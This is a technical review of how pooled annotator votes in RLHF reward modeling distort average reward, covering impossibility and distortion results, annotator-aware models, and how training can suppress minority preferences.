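### What no method can recover

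The Borda ranking results from the training method, and a developer could choose a different method without collecting any annotator IDs. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which a different method would help. Answer A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and answer C is worth 2 to everyone. If people always vote for what they prefer, A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, and it also has by far the highest average reward. But the Borda count ranks B first, because B beats C with 90% of the votes and so wins 65% of its comparisons on average.

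*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the rule, which can pass over an option that would win every head-to-head contest. Pooled votes are enough to find such an option. The Copeland rule, for example, ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win and would choose A.

Pooled vote shares can't determine the result of a plurality vote, which counts how many people rank each answer first, because that requires knowing how the same person voted across several pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among all rules that award points according to an answer's place in each person's ranking, the Borda count is essentially the only one that can be computed from pooled vote shares.

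A reward model also can't recover the average reward from pooled votes. The edgy answer won 56% of the votes against the bland one, although its average reward was lower. In a uniform population where everyone prefers the edgy answer by 0.24 points, it would also win 56% of the votes, but its average reward would be higher. The pooled votes are identical in the two populations, so any method that uses only those votes must give the same ranking for both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

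Shirali and colleagues proved that no method using pooled votes can guarantee, for every possible set of rewards, that it will find the ranking by average reward even slightly more often than a random guess would, no matter how many votes it has. Their proof covers any rule by which the chance of a vote changes continuously with the difference in rewards, including the Bradley–Terry formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this result for people who always vote for the answer they prefer.

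One proof starts with any population and adds a large number of people who don't care either way. If the newcomers make up 99% of the total, multiplying the original people's rewards by 100 keeps every answer's average reward the same. The pooled votes now come almost entirely from indifferent people, so they split nearly 50/50. As the number of newcomers grows and the original rewards are scaled up to match, the votes from any population approach 50/50, whichever answer has the highest average reward.

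The proof works only if there is no limit on how strongly people can feel. That is unrealistic at the extreme, but the two populations with 56% of the votes show that ordinary numbers can also reverse the ranking. A guess based on pooled votes can still be right, and a developer who has good reason to think that people differ little can rank answers this way with some confidence, but that reason has to come from outside the votes.

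A second impossibility result concerns a more modest goal. If people's preferences differ only moderately, an approximation relates the pooled votes to the average reward. Write *d* for the average difference in reward between two answers and *V* for the variance of that difference across people. Then

share of votes ≈ σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · V

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard training in effect sets V to zero. A developer who knew V could correct for some of the distortion without having to learn everyone's preferences.

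Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate V from pooled votes. M-estimators include maximum likelihood and most other common training methods. They assign a loss to each data point and choose the parameters that minimize the total. With unlimited votes, differences between people affect this total only through the share of votes each answer receives, so populations with the same shares produce the same estimate.

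No method can estimate V from pooled votes alone. V is 0 in the uniform population and about 10.9 in the one with the offended minority, yet both populations produce the same pooled votes. Pairs of votes from the same person are enough to estimate V, and Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct DPO.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, uses pooled votes to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. One version correctly detected that information was missing from the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness votes. It attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves, compared with 89% and 77% when all votes followed one instruction.

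The method gets this information by making assumptions about the scores, for instance that they follow a normal distribution and that a person's score for one answer is unrelated to their score for another. If people who like long summaries also tend to dislike short ones, the second assumption is false. Even a correct estimate would not show whether the variation came from different people, different instructions or one person judging inconsistently.

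### How much average reward can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the results can get. They scale everyone's rewards from 0 to 1 and assume that a person with reward u picks answer x over answer y with probability σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))), where s, which they call β, measures how closely votes follow rewards. A method's distortion is the highest average reward any model could achieve divided by the average reward the method achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average reward, and 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

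If each person casts one vote, no method can guarantee a distortion below

L = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

even with infinitely many votes. Standard training can do worse. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at most L², and when s is large it is at least about s, or twice the unavoidable minimum. The formulas give these values:

| s | Chance of voting for a perfect answer over a worthless one | Unavoidable distortion (L) | Upper limit for standard training (L²) |
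|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.0 | 25 |

The loss is small when votes are noisy and grows as people vote more decisively. Someone who always votes for the same answer reveals only which one they prefer, but occasional votes for the other answer also show something about how close the two are. In the example with X, Y and Z, Shirali and colleagues found that making everyone's votes noisier moved Y, the answer with the highest average reward, back into first place.

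L reaches its minimum in a population whose pooled votes don't reveal the best answer. For s = 5, suppose 20% of people give one special answer a reward of 1 and all others 0, while the remaining 80% give the special answer 0 and all others 0.1. Every pair of answers then splits the votes almost exactly 50/50, so the pooled votes don't distinguish the special answer from the rest, even though its average reward is 0.20, two and a half times the others' 0.08.

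Linked votes would expose it, because the same 20% of people would choose it repeatedly. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge this, and when each person casts two or more votes, the researchers can prove the lower bound only for methods that avoid answers that lose every head-to-head contest. Standard training is one of those methods, so the extra votes don't help it.

Adding the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point can greatly increase the distortion. The worst case for standard training then grows exponentially with s, and it has no upper limit if the dataset favors certain pairings. In the example with exponential growth, nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never writes, so the reward model learns mainly how the other answers fare against that one. The penalty then forces the language model to choose among those other answers, whose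 scores relative to each other are badly wrong. Developers often collect votes on answers that their own model wrote, which should make a mismatch between the compared answers and the starting model's answers less likely. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two match.

Nash learning from human feedback can avoid part of this loss without IDs. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in the pooled votes, rather than scoring each answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds L, with or without the penalty. It would not help in the summary example, though. Medium summaries win a majority against both alternatives, so without a penalty Nash learning would produce only medium summaries.

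The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Users choose between two models' answers, and the site fits a single Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In the worst case, another model on the list could be about s times as useful to the average user as the top model. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues warn that the ranking may be very sensitive to how often each model is shown.

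All these figures describe worst cases, in populations that the researchers designed to be difficult. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested a more ordinary case, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one vote per person, trained on the votes, and compared each group's average rating with the best that any fixed mix of coffees could have given that group. With Nash learning, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28, so it got a little under 80% of its best possible result. A method that used people's group memberships reduced the distortion to 1.08.

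Shirali and colleagues tested standard training on the language model Llama-3-8B, using HH-RLHF answers and simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO agreed on 67.4%. Most of DPO's errors probably had causes other than pooling, since it reached only 71.7% even when the researchers used votes from all three types on every pair.

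### The case for the Borda count

Whether a model should maximize the average reward is a question about values, and a developer might reasonably prefer the Borda count. It is a long-established voting rule, and it limits how much influence anyone can gain by feeling strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who criticize its use in the Pell Grant example, also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For example, a developer may not want to give full weight to a small group's enthusiasm for an answer that insults everyone else.

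A known weakness of the rule is that people can sometimes gain by voting insincerely, such as by voting against the strongest rival of their favorite answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. How much this matters in practice depends on whether annotators care about the finished model and know enough about the other votes to influence it.

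The Borda count and the average reward often produce the same ranking. They always do if everyone has the same rewards, and they nearly agree when people differ but no one's preferences are strong, because the logistic function is almost a straight line near zero. An option preferred by half a point gets 62.2% of the votes, and a straight line would give 62.5%. The approximation fails for strong preferences. At 3 points, the straight line would give 125%, which is impossible.

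Even strong disagreement can be harmless if it affects all answers alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks answers by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent between answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. The distribution must also meet a mild condition on its shape, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy. Medium summaries violate the same-distribution requirement because everyone gives them exactly 1 point, while short and long summaries get either 0 or 4. Pooled training is therefore most likely to go wrong when it compares an answer that divides people with one they rate alike.

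## How do annotator-aware models work, and do they beat pooling?

Pooled votes aren't enough to determine the average reward or whether a disagreement is persistent. The obvious remedy is to record which votes came from the same person and train a model that uses this information. At one extreme, these annotator-aware models make a small correction to DPO and need two votes from each person. At the other, they train a separate set of weights for every annotator and need hundreds of votes from each. Several clearly beat pooling at predicting how a known person will rate or label a text. The evidence is much weaker for predicting which of two AI answers a person will choose, which is what reward models have to learn.

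### What a fair comparison holds equal

Some annotator-aware models estimate the average reward, so that a single language model can serve everyone. Others predict each person's own votes, so that a language model can adapt to its user. A method can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other, so a comparison with pooling has to score the annotator-aware model and the pooled model on the same target.

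When the goal is to predict individual votes, how much an annotator-aware model can improve on pooling depends on how the annotators differ. In the divided population behind the 70/30 vote, a pooled model does best by always predicting A, which is right 70% of the time, while a model given each person's leaning is right 90% of the time. In the uniform population, no model can do better than 70%, even with information about the voter. So if an annotator-aware model fails to beat pooling, the model may be poor, or its annotators may not differ in a stable way.

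Both models should also learn from the same number of votes. If one gets three votes per pair and the other gets one, the extra votes alone could explain why the first performs better.

Model size matters too, because components for each annotator add parameters. *P-GenRM* (2026) introduces a reward model that infers a persona for each user, and also reports results for ordinary fine-tuned reward models of two sizes. Increasing the size from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy from 67.2% to 71.1% on a test drawn from Chatbot Arena, but made almost no difference on PRISM (63.3% and 63.4%). On the Arena data, an annotator-aware model could therefore score higher just because it is larger.

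The choice of test votes can mislead as well. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small pooled reward model 25 times on different subsets of the users in PRISM and in Community Alignment, and compared how well it predicted a vote when that vote was in the training data and when it was not. In PRISM, its success depended most on which of 21 chatbots had written the answers. In Community Alignment, it did much worse on unseen votes from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized this trait through people's prompts and preferences, so a pooled model can apparently learn something about who is voting without any IDs.

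To stop such information from leaking into the test, they kept all of a user's votes on one side of the split. That rule can't be applied strictly to an annotator-aware model, which needs some of a person's votes to predict the rest. The closest equivalent is probably to give both models the same early conversations from each person and test both on later ones.

Even a real gain in predicting votes may not produce a better language model. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) cites a benchmark of personal preferences on which the accuracy of reward models correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the language models they guided (rank correlation 0.08 to 0.31).

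### Two votes from each person

The least demanding method comes from Shirali and colleagues' *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. It aims at the average reward and corrects DPO for V, the variance across people in the difference in reward between two answers. Standard DPO predicts that A beats B with probability σ(h), where h is β times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. The corrected version predicts

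P(A preferred to B) = σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V

Here α sets the strength of the correction. The theory suggests a value of 1, and a value of 0 gives standard DPO.

To estimate V, the developer trains a second model, J, on pairs of votes that came from the same person. J predicts how likely one person is to make two particular choices. The developer then queries it about the same pair of answers twice. If *p* is a person's chance of choosing A over B, two of J's predictions matter:

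- J₁, the chance that the person chooses A both times, equals the average of p² across people.
- J₂, the chance that the person chooses A and then B, equals the average of p(1 − p).

Their sum is the average of *p*, which is just A's share of the pooled votes. So J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of *p* across people, or a quarter of the persistent disagreement τ. Dividing by the square of the logistic function's slope turns a variance in vote probabilities into a variance in rewards:

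V ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(h)²

Suppose half of the people prefer A by 1.5 points and the other half prefer B by 0.5 points, so A's average lead is 0.5 points. A wins 59.8% of the pooled votes, from which standard training estimates a lead of only 0.40. When votes are linked by annotator, J₁ is 0.405 and J₂ is 0.192, and the corrected formula gives a lead of 0.50.

The correction works less well when people feel strongly. In the summary example, pooling put medium summaries 0.013 points ahead instead of 0.33 points behind. Even if the developer knew the exact variance (3.56), the corrected formula with α = 1 would put medium summaries 0.11 points ahead, which is further from the truth than pooling's result. Near a 50/50 split, σ″ is almost zero, so the formula can correct very little.

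Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 prompts and 40 possible answers arranged in a circle. Three types of people each wanted answers at a different position, and the average reward was highest near the two outer positions. DPO favored the middle, while the corrected version already favored the outer positions at α = 1, and more strongly at higher values.

That result is encouraging, but it doesn't come from a test on real votes or a language model. J also has to predict how a person would vote if they saw the same pair twice. Most preference datasets contain hardly any such repetitions, so J would have to extrapolate from people's votes on different prompts. Imai and colleagues avoid the need for links by fitting a distribution of preference strengths to the votes, but this requires further assumptions.

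### Votes from every type of person

With richer data, a developer can recover the average reward exactly. Suppose the population consists of *n* equally common types of people, everyone of the same type has the same rewards, and the developer collects one vote from each type on every pair. Shirali and colleagues use only the pairs on which all types agree. For those, the loss is

−log σ(n · h)

where h compares the chosen answer with the rejected one. All other pairs get a loss of zero, so they have no influence on training.

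This works because Bradley–Terry odds multiply. If one type prefers A by a margin of *d* points, the odds that it votes for A are exp(*d*). The odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are the product of these odds, which equals the exponential of the sum of the margins. That sum is *n* times the average margin, so unanimous votes measure the average reward directly.

For example, types A and C prefer medium summaries to short ones by 1 point, and type B prefers short by 3. All three agree in only 9.4% of cases, but in 73% of those they agree on short, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. Dividing this by the three types gives the correct deficit for medium, 0.33 points.

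In that example, the method discards more than 90% of the pairs, and that share rises with the number of types. If ten types each choose between two answers independently and with equal probability, they all agree on an average of one pair in 512.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three annotator types, any loss that trains the language model directly on the votes and reliably finds the best model must ignore every pair on which annotators disagree. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry votes and a loss that depends on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the new and starting models give those answers. Roughly, how often votes split depends on how much each type likes each answer, and a single language model's probabilities reflect only the average.

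To avoid this problem, a developer has to give up direct training. They can instead train a separate reward model for each annotator type, average the models' scores, and use the averages to relabel the dataset. DPO on the new labels then targets the average reward, and every vote contributes to some type's reward model. However, the developer has to train and store several models, and still has to know which type each annotator belongs to.

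Shirali and colleagues also tried the unanimity loss in their test with Llama-3-8B and simulated length preferences. Compared with standard training, it raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO.

The two datasets in this comparison used different numbers of votes. Each label in the pooled dataset was a single vote by a randomly chosen type. For the other dataset, the researchers repeatedly drew votes from all three types until they agreed. This kept every pair but required at least three votes per label, and a pair like medium against short summaries would take 32 on average. The resulting labels are also less noisy, which would help even if everyone had the same taste. A better control would repeatedly draw three anonymous votes until they agreed, then train the pooled model on those labels.

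### A component for each annotator

Most annotator-aware models predict individual judgments. The simplest add two numbers per person, to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Raj trained one reward model on pooled PRISM choices and then fitted a line to the scores, from 0 to 100, that each participant *j* had given:

score = a_j · r(x, y) + b_j

The offset b_j captures generosity, and the slope a_j captures how far the person's scores move when the reward changes by a point. A line fitted to a handful of ratings mostly follows their noise, so Raj pulled each person's numbers toward the population average. For the slope, the final value is

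w_j · (own slope) + (1 − w_j) · (average slope), with w_j = S / (S + E_j)

S is the variance of true slopes across people, and E_j is the error variance of this person's estimate, which shrinks as they rate more answers. If 20 ratings give a weight of 0.5, then 5 ratings give 0.2 and 80 give 0.8. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because the estimate for someone with few ratings comes mostly from everyone else's data.

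Across 1,394 participants, the typical error on held-out scores was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each participant, and 23.3 with partial pooling. Partial pooling beat separate lines for 77% of participants. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, partial pooling reduced the error by 9.7% compared with the single line, a similar proportion.

But the share of answer pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at exactly 68.3%, because a rising line never changes which of two answers scores higher. Much of the improvement also remained when Raj scrambled the rewards, so that part came from knowing how generously each annotator scored. IDs clearly help to predict scores here, but this model cannot represent two people who want different answers.

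Models with more parameters per person can represent more complex differences between annotators. In 2022, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran built a model with one language model shared by all annotators and a separate output layer for each. It predicts every annotator's label for a text, takes the majority prediction as its verdict, and uses the spread of the predictions to measure uncertainty.

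Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, used learned vectors instead of separate layers. One vector represents the annotator. Another is the average of vectors for the labels that the person gave to other texts, so it summarizes their labeling habits. The model adds these to its representation of the text, with a weight that depends on both the text and the person:

text vector + k · (annotator vector), with k = (W₁ · text) · (W₂ · annotator)

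Training adjusts the vectors and the matrices W₁ and W₂ together to maximize the probability of each person's labels. These additions make the model less than 1% larger, so size can't explain the gains.

Deng and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of real labels, five of which had more than 50 annotators. The table shows the percentage of individual labels that a small BERT language model predicted correctly. The "vectors" columns give the best of three versions.

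| Task | Annotators | Text only | ID pasted into text | Vectors | New people: text only | New people: vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 819 | 75.1 | 64.8 | 76.7 | 74.9 | 74.2 |
| Emotion | 82 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Humor | 1,059 | 54.3 | 52.1 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Inference | 496 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 44.4 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 47.1 | 39.2 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 40.8 |

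The vectors helped on all five tasks for annotators who were in the training data. They helped a great deal on sentiment, the dataset in which nearly a third of the annotators rarely matched the majority label. They never helped noticeably for annotators who were not in the training data, and they sometimes hurt performance.

The gain will probably be smaller for preference comparisons than for sentiment labels. The vector of labeling habits alone raised sentiment accuracy from 47.1% to 62.9%, and it only records which of the five labels a person tends to use, such as whether they avoid "very negative". These habits mostly cancel out when people choose between two answers, as generosity in rating does.

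### Why an ID alone can fail

Pasting the ID into the text made predictions worse on four of the five tasks. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) also found that including the ID made predictions worse. They predicted how offensive individual Americans would find online comments, on a scale from 0 to 4, with about 20 ratings per person. The input to their language model was a short plain-English description of the annotator, followed by the comment. The description could include demographics, survey answers about the person's life online, or both.

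| Information about the annotator | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

A language model already associates words like "parent" or "politically independent" with certain opinions, but it needs many examples to learn what an annotator's ID code predicts. On the same data, Gordon and colleagues (2022) used a network designed to handle such codes. Fleisig and colleagues report that its error fell from 0.81 with demographics to 0.61 with both demographics and IDs. So the IDs contained plenty of useful information that the language model didn't learn to use.

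The descriptions probably also helped partly by identifying individual annotators. The dataset had no IDs, so the researchers created one for each distinct set of answers, and fewer than 9% of these sets fit more than one annotator. If the same people appeared in the training and test data, as seems likely, the model could use a full description as an ID. With a shorter description that gave only the person's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, the model reached an error of 0.79. The shorter description would identify far fewer people, so the gain from it probably reflects what people who share those traits have in common.

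Some of the other figures are hard to explain. When gender was the only information about the annotator, the error was 1.0, well above the 0.88 for a model with no annotator information. Even if gender is uninformative, adding it shouldn't raise the error that much, so the results may vary a good deal between training runs.

Orlikowski and colleagues found no such benefit from demographics, but their baseline already had a component for each annotator, whereas Fleisig and colleagues' baseline used only the text.

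Fleisig and colleagues used one model to predict which group a comment targeted and another to predict how individual annotators from that group would rate it. The error for the group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The first model identified exactly the right groups for 58 of 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand.

Larger language models can have the same trouble with IDs. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters to imitate individual annotators, including the reasons they gave. The two tasks, each with four annotators, were judging whether one sentence follows from another and rating how similar two questions are. For each task, the team trained a shared adapter (a small set of extra weights) on all four annotators, with the annotator's ID in the prompt, and a separate adapter for each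 annotator.

A classifier measured imitation by estimating the probability that a set of 20 outputs came from the intended annotator. Guessing would give 25%.

| Task and model | Recognizable, shared with ID | Recognizable, separate | Correct label, shared with ID | Correct label, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Qwen3 | 31.2% | 84.5% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| Inference, Llama 3.2 | 25.6% | 90.9% | 57.5% | 51.2% |
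| Similarity, Qwen3 | 80.0% | 92.9% | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| Similarity, Llama 3.2 | 30.5% | 96.3% | 38.5% | 45.0% |

In three of the four cases, the shared adapter's output barely depended on which annotator it was supposed to imitate. Chen and colleagues suggest that it learned an average of the four annotators because training on each one's data adjusted the same weights.

Results on the labels were more mixed. Separate adapters were clearly better than the shared one in one case, about equal in two and worse in the fourth. They had four times as many adapter weights in total, but each learned from only a quarter of the data. The shared adapter apparently missed mostly the way people explain themselves, such as how long they write or how often they hedge. That may not matter much for a reward model, which only has to predict choices. The experiment had four people per task and no comparisons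 between AI answers, so it can't settle whether an ID is enough for preference data.

Disagreement between annotators can serve as training data. Chen and colleagues continued training the separate adapters with DPO, treating an annotator's own response as chosen and another annotator's response to the same item as rejected. On the inference task, this made Qwen3's imitations slightly more recognizable (86.7%) but barely changed its label accuracy.

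Training a separate adapter for each person takes a lot of compute when there are thousands of annotators. It also requires a lot of data from each person, and the annotators studied here had supplied hundreds of labels with explanations.

### Groups and shared tastes

Most annotators give far fewer votes, so many methods describe a person by what they share with others. The simplest sorts annotators into groups and trains a reward model for each. It assigns annotator *i* to the group *k* whose reward model makes that person's votes most probable:

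group of i = the k that maximizes Σ log P_k(vote), summed over all of i's votes

Each reward model learns from the votes of its own group of annotators. Dawid and Skene's method has a similar structure, but it estimates how often annotators err rather than what they prefer.

Low-rank models allow more gradual differences. They learn a few shared reward functions f₁, f₂ and so on, perhaps one that favors brevity and one that favors caution, and describe each person by a set of weights:

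r_j(x, y) = w_j1 · f₁(x, y) + w_j2 · f₂(x, y) + …

With five shared functions, a developer has to estimate only five numbers per person.

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, infers the description from the votes. One network, the encoder, reads some of a person's votes and produces a probability distribution *q* over a short vector *z*. The reward model then scores answers with *z* as an additional input. Training maximizes

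average of log σ(r(x, w, z) − r(x, l, z)) − KL(q(z | votes) ‖ p(z))

where *w* is the chosen answer and *l* the rejected one. The second term penalizes the encoder when its distribution strays from a fixed standard distribution *p*. With few votes to go on, the penalty keeps the description vague, much like partial pooling. The encoder can also describe a new person without retraining. Poddar and colleagues' tests with language models used simulated users, so they show that the method can find differences that researchers have built in.

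Real comparisons with real worker IDs are a harder test. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used the TL;DR summaries, whose original files identify the workers. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a vector for each of 21 workers, then split the workers into two groups by how similar their vectors were. A pooled reward model predicted 52.1% of the held-out choices correctly, while the models for the two groups predicted 53.2% and 52.7%.

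Shashidhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the groups help, but random guessing would score 50%, so none of the three models had learned much about anyone's preferences. Even with 10,000 test votes per model, each score would have a standard error of half a percentage point, and the researchers report no error bars. Each group model was also presumably tested only on its own group's votes, and the researchers don't report how well the pooled model did on those votes.

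The groups may be due to chance. When each worker was represented by a vector of eight numbers, similarities between workers ranged from −0.88 to 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the vectors were random, about two of the 210 pairs of workers would have a similarity of at least 0.8 or at most −0.8. The researchers used vectors of 16 numbers to form the groups, and the strongest similarity they mention there is 0.45. Random vectors would exceed that in more than a dozen pairs. The workers may still have wanted different summaries, since a reward model this weak couldn't have detected much disagreement. A stronger base model and a run with shuffled worker IDs would make the test informative.

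### A new person, from a few examples

A deployed model mostly serves people who never worked as annotators. It has no vector or adapter for them, and the vectors in Deng and colleagues' tests did not help with new people. One alternative is to train a model on many people's votes so that it learns to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples in its input.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyzed a very simple version. Each person has a vector θ of weights on known features of an answer. The model sees *N* of the person's votes. For vote *i*, dᵢ is the difference between the two answers' features, and zᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the person chose. For a new pair with feature difference *d*, the model predicts

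P(second answer preferred) = σ( (1/N) · Σ zᵢ · (dᵢ · U d) )

The model averages the feature differences that the person voted for and compares the new pair with that average. It learns the matrix U during training and uses the same U for everyone.

Sun and colleagues prove that this model gets some people's weights wrong even with unlimited examples. The cause is again the curve of the logistic function. With a single feature that always differs by one point, a person with a weight of 1 produces an average signal of 0.46, and a person with a weight of 3 produces 0.91. The second signal is only about twice the first, so if U is right for the first person, the model will estimate the second person's weight at just under 2 instead of 3.

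This failure comes from using one fixed matrix to decode everybody's votes. In their setting, ordinary logistic regression on the new person's votes would recover the weights as the votes accumulate, provided that the features vary enough. They therefore go too far in describing the failure as a fundamental limit of binary votes.

More complex models can still predict poorly for people whose tastes differ from those in the training data. In a simulation, a version of GPT-2 correctly predicted 92.5% of votes by new people who resembled those it was trained on, but only 69.4% of votes by people with a different kind of taste. Accuracy for the latter group rose to 87.5% when the model also received how long people took to decide, which indicates how strongly they feel.

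Sun and colleagues then used real choices by 42 people between pairs of foods. For people unlike those in the training data, accuracy was 58.1% after 4 examples, 62.5% after 8 and 63.1% after 16. When the model also used response times, accuracy after 16 examples reached 70.5%. These results suggest that the first few examples help the most, but Sun and colleagues report no accuracy for a pooled model without examples. The model's features also came from each participant's own ratings of the foods, so it started with a lot of personal information that a chatbot would not have.

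Chen and colleagues tried the same idea on their four inference annotators by putting 50 of an annotator's labels and explanations into the prompt, along with a short profile. The label accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 47.2% to 54.5%, still below the 63.7% for separate adapters. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 65.5% with the same kind of prompt and no further training, so a large enough model may make separate adapters unnecessary for predicting labels. But the 50 examples also show the model how the task works. Nobody ran the prompt with a different annotator's examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from information about the individual annotator.

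## What happens to minority preferences in the trained model?

A single language model trained on pooled votes and offered to everyone can't give every user the answers they prefer. It may also reflect minority preferences less often than annotators voted for them. Optimization can turn a modest majority in the votes into near certainty that the model will give the majority's answer, so a preference that 30% of annotators share may almost vanish from the model's answers.

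### From 70% of the votes to almost all of the answers

Suppose 70% of votes favor answer A and 30% favor answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A leads by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. With the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, weighted by β, reinforcement learning then changes the odds of A as follows:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

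If the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives A 70% of the time, which matches A's share of the votes. If β is 0.1, the odds are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. The table shows how often the trained model gives A in these and other cases:

| Penalty weight β | Starting model gives A 50% of the time | Starting model gives A 10% of the time | Starting model gives A 1% of the time |
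|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 38% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 88% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 98% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper points out that without a penalty, even a 51/49 split produces a model that gives only the majority's answer, because always choosing the higher-scoring answer earns the most reward.

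The penalty prevents this, but it pulls the model toward the starting model's output distribution, which may not match anyone's preferences. With β = 1 and a starting model that rarely writes A, the trained model gives A only 21% of the time, although 70% of the votes favor it. If the starting model never writes an answer, the trained model won't either, however many people want it. The penalty can therefore suppress majority preferences as well as minority ones, even if the reward model is perfect.

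To see how strongly starting models favor one response over another, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model often assigned one response a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's predicted votes were much more even. They suspect that length is the reason, since a text's probability shrinks with every added word. Users could still see both kinds of answer despite this gap. A model can give each long answer a tiny probability and still write long answers half of the time, because there are so many of them.

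Xiao et al. (2024) propose replacing the KL penalty used in standard RLHF with a term that rewards variety, so that if annotators split 70/30 between two answers, the model gives those answers in the same proportions. In their tests, a practical version of this method reduced the mismatch between the language model's and the reward model's preferences (measured as KL divergence) from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. The method needs no annotator IDs, but without information about the user, the model can't match the minority answer to the people who prefer it.

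Losses that may matter little individually can add up. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user whose tastes in formality, detail and style all differ from the majority's, so the model is wrong for them on all three. If three unrelated features each split people 70/30, about 3% of people are in the minority on all three, and only 34% are in the majority on all three. A model that always follows the majority would therefore get at least one feature wrong for most people.

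### Reward models on disputed pairs

The calculation assumed that the reward model learns the 70/30 split accurately. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models detect such splits, using Llama-3-8B and the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they trained one model on the majority labels and another on all the votes. They then recorded each model's predicted probability that its higher-scoring answer would win a vote. The table shows the average for about 500 held-out pairs per dataset.

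| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Annotators diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Annotators diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

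In MultiPref, at most three of the four annotators (75%) can support the same answer on a diverging pair. The model trained on majority labels is overconfident on these pairs because its confidence averages 80%. Training on all the votes lowers the average to 66%, which is reasonable for a split vote. But the same model averages 67% on pairs where nobody opposed the majority, so it still can't distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. The HelpSteer2 models distinguish them slightly better.

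Even the more moderate scores can produce a one-sided language model. If a reward model gives A a 66% chance of beating B and β is 0.1, a language model that was equally likely to produce A or B before training will be about 760 times as likely to produce A afterward.

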